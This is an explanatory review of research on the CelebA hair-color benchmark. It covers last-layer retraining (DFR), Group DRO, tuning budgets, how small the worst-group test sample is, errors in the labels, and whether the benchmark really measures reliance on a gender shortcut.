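Most image networks train first on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs of objects and animals. Features learned from ImageNet alone reach 73.1%, so they already contain a fair amount of the information about hair color. Standard training on CelebA adds another 15 points, even though the resulting classifier fails on most blond men.

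A network whose features were trained without any blond men classified 21.7% of the worst group correctly with its original last layer and 89.0% with a new one. It had evidently learned from women a representation of blond hair that also works for men. This makes it unlikely that men's hair is too hard to see in these photographs.

The 80.7% fits the memorization account. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that a network's features for the blond men it trained on differ from its features for new blond men, so weights that suit the first set don't suit the second. They plotted the features on Waterbirds and found such a shift. Leaving the blond men out of the first stage avoids the problem, which would explain why the network that had never seen them did better.

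One more comparison limits what we can conclude from DFR. Kirichenko and colleagues took a network trained only on ImageNet and trained all its layers on the balanced validation images, without CelebA's training set, and it reached 84.4%. A few hundred balanced photographs are therefore enough to learn a fairly good hair-color classifier, and the full training set adds only about four points. Hair color is not hard to learn here, so it is less surprising than it first seems that standard training learns it.

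### Better features and Group DRO's features

If the last layer is where standard training goes wrong, methods such as Group DRO may work mainly by improving that layer. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested this by training networks in several ways and then refitting the last layer of each with DFR. These are the worst-group accuracies on CelebA:

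| Training method | Original last layer | Refitted last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44% | 89% |
| Equal weight for each hair class | 46% | 88% |
| Equal weight for each hair class, early stopping | 77% | 90% |
| Equal weight for each group | 49% | 85% |
| Equal weight for each group, early stopping | 84% | 90% |
| Group DRO | 66% | 90% |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 91% | 91% |

Refitting narrows the range of scores from 44–91% to 85–91% and leaves standard training within two points of the best. It does not improve the best Group DRO runs, which suggests that their last layers were already close to optimal. Early stopping matters a great deal for the original last layers and much less for the features.

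Izmailov and colleagues also trained 78 networks of different designs on CelebA. The ones with the best average accuracy still classified only 40% to 50% of the worst group correctly, but they had better features. Across the networks, worst-group accuracy after refitting rose almost linearly, by about 4.6 points for each additional point of average accuracy. The best result was 92.2%, from a ConvNext network that had first been trained on a larger version of ImageNet. Another ConvNext matched DFR's original result of 88.3%, even though its features were never trained on CelebA. A high score after refitting can therefore reflect the earlier training as much as what the network learned from CelebA.

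They used the same technique to measure how well a last layer could predict gender from the features. For many of the networks, accuracy was lower after training on CelebA than before. If standard training mainly taught a network to represent gender, we would expect accuracy to rise. A network could still use gender when the hair is unclear, though, because gender can become harder to predict from the features overall and still influence the answer.

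### Gender or the threshold

Balancing the four groups breaks the link between hair color and gender. It also makes half of the images blond, so the classifier becomes more likely to predict "blond" for everyone. The second change could raise accuracy on blond men even if the classifier relied on gender as much as before.

The odds calculation from the first section, which put the threshold for "blond" at a likelihood ratio of about 48 for a man and 3 for a woman, shows roughly how large each effect is. If we make the two hair classes equally common but keep the proportion of men in each class the same, both thresholds fall by a factor of 5.7, to about 8.4 for a man and 0.55 for a woman. Hair with a likelihood ratio of 10 then counts as blond for both, although the man's threshold is still 15 times the woman's. Only balancing the groups brings both thresholds to 1.

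The DFR paper by Kirichenko and colleagues cites an earlier one, Menon, Rawat and Kumar's *Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation* (2020), which used part of the training data either to refit the classifier or to correct its threshold. Threshold correction changes the score at which the network classifies someone as blond, without changing its features or their relative weights. To the extent that it works, the failure on blond men comes from where the threshold is set, and a higher worst-group score doesn't prove that the network has stopped using gender.

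Class balance seems to account for much of the gain in the table above. Giving each hair class equal weight, with early stopping, raised worst-group accuracy from 44% to 77% without using gender in the training loss, although gender labels helped determine when to stop. Using gender to weight the groups equally added seven points, and Group DRO added another seven.

Kirichenko and colleagues also refitted the last layer on training images, sampling either the hair classes or the four groups equally often. Balancing the classes gave 52.9% and balancing the groups gave 56.1%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Balancing the groups on validation images gave 67.7%, still far below DFR's 88.3%. They attribute this gap to repeating the same 182 images of blond men, whereas DFR discards images from the larger groups. DFR also uses an L1 penalty and averages ten fits, so discarding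 images may not be the whole reason. Either way, DFR's score depends on more than gender labels.

### Whether the new layer still uses the shortcut

A last layer can only reweight the features it receives. If a single feature responds both to blond hair and to something typical of women, no weight on that feature can separate the two. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) looked for such mixed features in Waterbirds and in a set of skin photographs, where the task is to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. Nearly half of the benign training images, but none of the malignant ones, show a colored patch stuck to the skin.

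DFR raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%. It set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero, including those on features that responded mainly to patches. But heatmaps showed that some of the remaining features responded to the lesion in images without a patch and to the patch in images with one. Le and colleagues conclude that DFR reduces the influence of the shortcut without removing it.

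The heatmaps show only a handful of examples, and Le and colleagues warn that such maps may be inaccurate. They also had to paste patches onto some malignant images, because no real one had a patch. After refitting, accuracy was 98.6% on those images, compared with 85.8% on malignant images without a patch. A classifier that still associated patches with benign lesions should have done worse on the patched images, so it may have learned to recognize the pasted patches. They did not test CelebA, but the objection plausibly applies there too. For example, a feature that responds to long blond hair would work for most blond people but miss many of the men.

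Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, ask why a last layer would prefer the wrong features in the first place. A linear probe is a classifier like DFR's new last layer, fitted to the features of a finished network. The usual L2 penalty on its weights amounts to

τ × Σ vₖ² / sₖ²,

where vₖ is the contribution of direction k in the feature space after rescaling, sₖ² is the variance of the features in that direction, and τ is the strength of the penalty. For the same contribution, a direction with a variance of 100 costs a hundredth as much as one with a variance of 1. The probe will therefore tend to use whatever varies most between images, even if something else predicts the label more reliably. This is close to the argument by Puli and colleagues that a larger shortcut needs a smaller weight.

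Whitening removes the preference without gender labels by rescaling the features so that they are uncorrelated and have the same variance in every direction. On CelebA, it significantly improved the worst-group accuracy of a probe that weighted the two hair classes equally. Holstege and colleagues also show that, for a linear classifier on centered features, whitening with an L2 penalty is equivalent to the simplest form of spectral decoupling, the penalty on large outputs described in the previous section.

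Adding whitening to DFR made no significant difference on CelebA. Holstege and colleagues suggest that DFR's weights already depend much less on the high-variance directions, and their measurements support this. Whitening helps only if the misleading cue varies more than the useful one, but the measurements do not identify what the high-variance directions represent on CelebA. Those directions could represent gender, hair length, or some mixture of the two.

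## What the benchmark measures and where it falls short

Researchers rank these repairs by worst-group accuracy on CelebA, often based on differences of one or two percentage points. Such a ranking means little unless they tuned the methods equally well, tested them on enough blond men and had correct labels for those men.

### How far tuning alone can go

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues gave seven methods the same tuning budget. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each, ran every combination five times, and picked both the winner and the epoch at which to stop by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Four of the methods simply balance the data, either by discarding images from the larger classes or groups (subsampling) or by drawing the smaller ones more often (reweighting). These are the results on CelebA, with standard deviations over the five runs:

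| Method | Gender labels in training | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 79.7% ± 3.7 |
| JTT | No | 75.6% ± 7.7 |
| Subsampling the hair classes | No | 79.9% ± 3.3 |
| Reweighting the hair classes | No | 82.9% ± 2.2 |
| Reweighting the groups | Yes | 84.3% ± 1.8 |
| Subsampling the groups | Yes | 85.6% ± 2.3 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9% ± 1.1 |

The usual figure for standard training is 41% to 47%. Part of the difference comes from regularization, since the five best settings for standard training all used an L2 penalty of 0.1. But Sagawa, Koh and colleagues got only 37.8% with nominally the same penalty, so the learning rate matters too. Puli and colleagues tried standard training with eight combinations of learning rate and penalty, and only two passed 60%. The best run had a large learning rate and a strong penalty. Its loss of about 0.4 corresponds to giving the correct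 answer a probability of about 67%, so this network was far from memorizing its training set.

Worst-group accuracy also depends heavily on when training stops. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models on 12 datasets and compared rules for deciding when to stop. On CelebA, stopping at the highest overall accuracy left worst-group accuracy an average of 18.6 points below what the best possible stopping point would have given. The gap was only 5.0 points when they stopped at the highest accuracy on the worse of the two hair classes, a rule that needs no gender labels.

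So the 79.7% and the two settings out of eight are compatible. Someone who tries a few settings and selects by average accuracy will usually see the failure on blond men, but searching 50 settings with gender labels for the validation set can remove most of that failure.

This makes some published gains look less impressive. JTT beat standard training by 34 points in the paper that introduced it, but trailed by 4 points when both had the same budget. With a standard deviation of 7.7, that 4-point gap could easily be due to chance. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found no significant difference on CelebA among the four methods that train without gender labels, or among the three that use them. Subsampling the groups reached 85.6% with only 5,548 of the 162,770 training images. They conclude that either the benchmark tasks are too easy or the reweighting methods make poor use of the remaining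 data.

### What 180 photographs can show

Each blond man in the test set is worth 0.56 points. If a classifier's true accuracy on blond men is p, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

√(p × (1 − p) / 180).

At 88% this is 2.4 points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±5 points. At 50% the interval is about ±7.

The gap between 47% and 88% is 74 photographs, so there is no doubt that the repairs help, but it is much less clear which repair works best. *HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier methods with its own, which refits the last layer on features altered to help with the hardest validation images. The top four scores on CelebA are 88.3% for DFR, 88.9% for Group DRO, 89.2% for HSFM and 89.3% for LISA, which trains on blends of images. The highest and lowest of these scores differ by less than two photographs.

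The reported standard deviation for HSFM is only 0.2 points, but it describes three training runs tested on the same 180 men. More runs would better show how much results vary with training, but they wouldn't reduce the uncertainty from testing on so few men.

Testing two networks on the same images helps somewhat, because only the images on which they disagree affect the comparison. If exactly one network is right on 18 of the 180 images, the better network must get about 8 more right than the other, a lead of 4.6 points, for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. By that standard, even DDB, which generates extra training images and scored 85.8%, is not clearly worse than HSFM.

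For methods near the top of the table, the worst group may not be blond men. HSFM's average accuracy is 90.6%, and 87% of the test images show non-blond people, so it must misclassify roughly 10% of those images, and its worst group could be non-blond women.

Researchers could measure accuracy more precisely fairly easily by using more of CelebA's photographs for testing. The dataset has 1,749 images of blond men across its training, validation and test sets. Researchers could rotate the splits so that each image is used for testing once, keeping all photographs of a person together. This would shrink the confidence interval around an accuracy of 88% to about ±1.5 points, but it would require training each method several times.

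### Errors in the labels

Wu and colleagues had two people independently label the same 1,000 CelebA images. The two labelers disagreed about Male on 23 images and about Blond_Hair on 101, which is a lot given that only about 150 images in such a sample would carry the Blond_Hair label.

Wu and colleagues estimated error rates only for labels on which their annotators agreed at least 95% of the time, so they gave no estimate for Blond_Hair. For gender, they judged the label wrong on 4.2% of 500 images labeled male and 0.18% of 563 images labeled not male.

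An error rate of 4.2% sounds harmless, but the training set has 68,261 images labeled male and only 1,387 of them are also labeled blond. Assume that the 4.2% holds for the whole training set, that all the errors are women, and that these women are blond as often as other women in CelebA. Then

68,261 × 0.042 × 0.242 ≈ 690

of the "blond men" would be blond women, which is half the group.

The duplicate images in CelebA suggest a much smaller number. Wu and colleagues found 5,068 pairs of duplicate face pictures, and 4,488 of the images in these pairs are labeled male. If 4.2% of those male labels were wrong, there would be about 188 errors. If the errors were independent, nearly all of them would conflict with the label on the other copy, but only 12 pairs have conflicting labels. If those 12 were the only errors, the calculation above would give about 44 women among the 1,387, or 3%.

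Neither figure is reliable. Comparing duplicates misses any error that the labeling company made on both copies. Such errors are likely if its staff judged the same face the same way each time or labeled all of a person's photographs together. The 4.2% may include mistakes by Wu and colleagues' annotators, who saw only cropped faces.

The behavior of trained networks suggests that half is too high. The standard network of Yazdan Parast and colleagues got 30.6% of the worst group right with an average accuracy of 95.8%, which is possible only if it classified at least 71% of blond women correctly. If half of the "blond men" were ordinary blond women, it should have scored at least 36% on the group, and probably more. (This is weak evidence, since the sampling error on 30.6% is nearly 7 points and the women who get mislabeled may look unusual.)

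Blond women mislabeled as men would raise the score for blond men, because standard networks classify most blond women correctly. If a tenth of the test group were women, a score of 47.2% would mean that the network classified only about 43% of the actual men correctly.

Errors in the hair label would have the opposite effect. The two copies have different Blond_Hair labels in 112 of the duplicate pairs, compared with 1,606 images labeled blond. Some of these conflicts may reflect real differences, since the copies can differ in brightness. But the test set has only 180 "blond men", so even rare errors matter. If 1% of the test set's non-blond men were wrongly labeled blond, they would make up 75 of those 180, and a classifier that judged hair color perfectly would score 58% on the group. The true error rate must be lower, since several methods score close to 90%.

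Puli and colleagues found such errors among the images their network got wrong. They had trained it on groups of equal size, and it reached 89% accuracy on the worst group. They displayed 56 of its mistakes. Many showed blond people labeled non-blond, including a man, and one showed a non-blond woman labeled blond. These images can't give an error rate for the labels, because they were all ones the network had missed, but they do suggest that label errors account for some of the missing 11 points. Relabeling the 180 test images would take little work and would show how many.

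Even a correct Male label would only record which of two categories an annotator chose after looking at a photograph, not how the person identifies. This may be good enough for testing a classifier, since the classifier is also given only the photograph. But annotators presumably judge by beards, makeup and hair length, so the label partly summarizes the cues that researchers would like to tell apart.

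In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) argue on ethical grounds that researchers should not use CelebA for benchmarking at all, even though it passes all three of their validity tests. They object that a binary gender attribute assigned by an outsider reinforces views that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people.

### Shortcut or rare class

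The tests of Bell and colleagues ask whether standard training fails on some groups, whether the benchmark separates good methods from bad ones, and whether it ranks methods in the same way as similar benchmarks do. To decide which benchmarks are similar, they compute

K = log [ P(correct labels | reweighted network) / P(correct labels | standard network) ]

on the worst group's test images, where the reweighted network gives each training image a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group. A high K is supposed to mean that the spurious correlation is what makes the task hard. CelebA has the highest K of all the datasets they report, at 2.39, compared with 1.32 for Waterbirds.

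This doesn't settle whether CelebA tests for shortcuts, because reweighting the groups also balances the hair classes, and that alone could raise K. CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, has a K of 1.35, about the same as Waterbirds, yet Yang and colleagues classify it as having imbalance but no spurious correlation. They classify CelebA as having both a spurious correlation and class imbalance. Bell and colleagues showed that artificially strengthening the correlation in CelebA raises K, so the correlation does contribute.

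Balancing the hair classes can improve worst-group accuracy even without gender labels. When Yang and colleagues withheld gender labels from both training and tuning, standard training scored 57.6% on the worst group and JTT scored 48.3%. Sampling the two hair classes equally often scored 74.1%, the best of the methods they tested, and a class-balanced version of DFR scored 73.7%. The 16.5-point gain from equal sampling over standard training is hard to attribute to removing a gender shortcut, because the method uses no information about gender.

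Worst-group accuracy also does not reflect precision, the share of a classifier's answers of one kind that are right. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tend to have lower worst-case precision, and the effect is large on CelebA. By the accuracies in the first section, the standard network is right about 81% of the time when it answers "blond". DFR's average of 91.3% and worst-group score of 88.3% imply a precision of just over 60%. If DFR mislabels non-blond men and women as blond at the same rate, only about one in five of the men it calls blond is labeled blond in the dataset, compared with about three in five for the standard network. Whether DFR is an improvement depends on what the classifier is for.

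Class imbalance does not fully explain the failure, though, because classifiers also fail on versions of CelebA where blond and non-blond images are equally common. Yazdan Parast and colleagues built one with 5,000 blond women, 5,000 non-blond men, 100 blond men and 100 non-blond women. They trained a linear classifier on features from CLIP, a network that learned from images paired with captions. On a test set with 100 images per group, it scored 74.5% on average and 50.0% on the worst group. If it was nearly perfect on the two large groups, it must have classified only about half of each small group correctly. Their own method raised worst-group accuracy to 81.0%.

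Gender is a far better cue for hair color in this version than in the original, since guessing from gender alone would be right 98% of the time in training. This version shows that using gender as a shortcut can cause the failure, but not how much of the original failure the shortcut causes.

Delzer and Bender built a version closer to the original. Half of the non-blond people are men, as in CelebA, and 2% of the blond people are men, compared with 6% in CelebA. The main difference is that blond and non-blond people are equally common. A network trained the standard way still classified only 40.6% of the blond men correctly. The weakness of this version is its small training set, which has 800 images, including 8 of blond men. The network also started from random parameters, so it may have seen too few blond men to learn to classify them.

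The established repairs did almost nothing on this dataset:

| Method | Worst group, one minority | Worst group, two minorities |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 40.6% | 38.2% |
| DFR | 41.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 43.0% | 39.4% |
| RR-ClArC | 66.1% | 55.8% |
| CFKD | 67.9% | 52.1% |

The test set has 165 blond men, and neither DFR nor Group DRO changed the number classified correctly by more than four. Delzer and Bender refitted DFR's last layer on 32 training images that the network had already memorized, which they acknowledge probably hurt DFR's performance. They also applied Group DRO to a network that was already trained instead of training one from scratch. Tuning was close to guesswork because the validation set had only two blond men, so accuracy on them could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

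The two methods that did better were RR-ClArC and CFKD. RR-ClArC finds a direction in the network's features that represents gender and penalizes the network for responding to it. CFKD generates altered images that change the network's prediction, has a teacher check whether the hair color changed, and trains the network on the images where it did not. The teacher in these experiments was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert, so CFKD had help that the other methods lacked.

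The standard benchmark has a comparatively large number of blond men, with 1,387 for training and 182 for tuning. DFR's 88.3% depends on those 182, so a hospital with eight examples of a rare case should not expect a similar gain.

### Models that did not train on CelebA

Unlike the classifiers discussed so far, many current models can answer a question about hair color without learning the task from CelebA's skewed images. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe et al., 2025) argues that CelebA and Waterbirds do not challenge such models. We would expect this if the failure comes from the group counts, since a model that never trained on the task has not learned how rarely CelebA labels a man blond. It could still have learned a similar association from other data. A fair test would also measure its accuracy on non-blond people, because a model that answers "blond" too often will do well on blond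 men.

These models can do well on CelebA and still rely on shortcuts. Hosseini and colleagues had GPT-4 propose objects that often appear alongside a target object, then compared how well models recognize the target with and without them. On COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, GPT-4o-mini recognized 88.0% of targets when the companion object was present and 67.6% when it was absent. For each target, they report the companion with the largest gap, which exaggerates the typical effect. Most of the models they tested are small and date from 2024 or earlier.

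Building a classifier on top of a broadly trained model does not prevent the failure either. The network that scored 50.0% on the rebuilt CelebA used CLIP's features, and only its last layer was trained on the skewed photographs.
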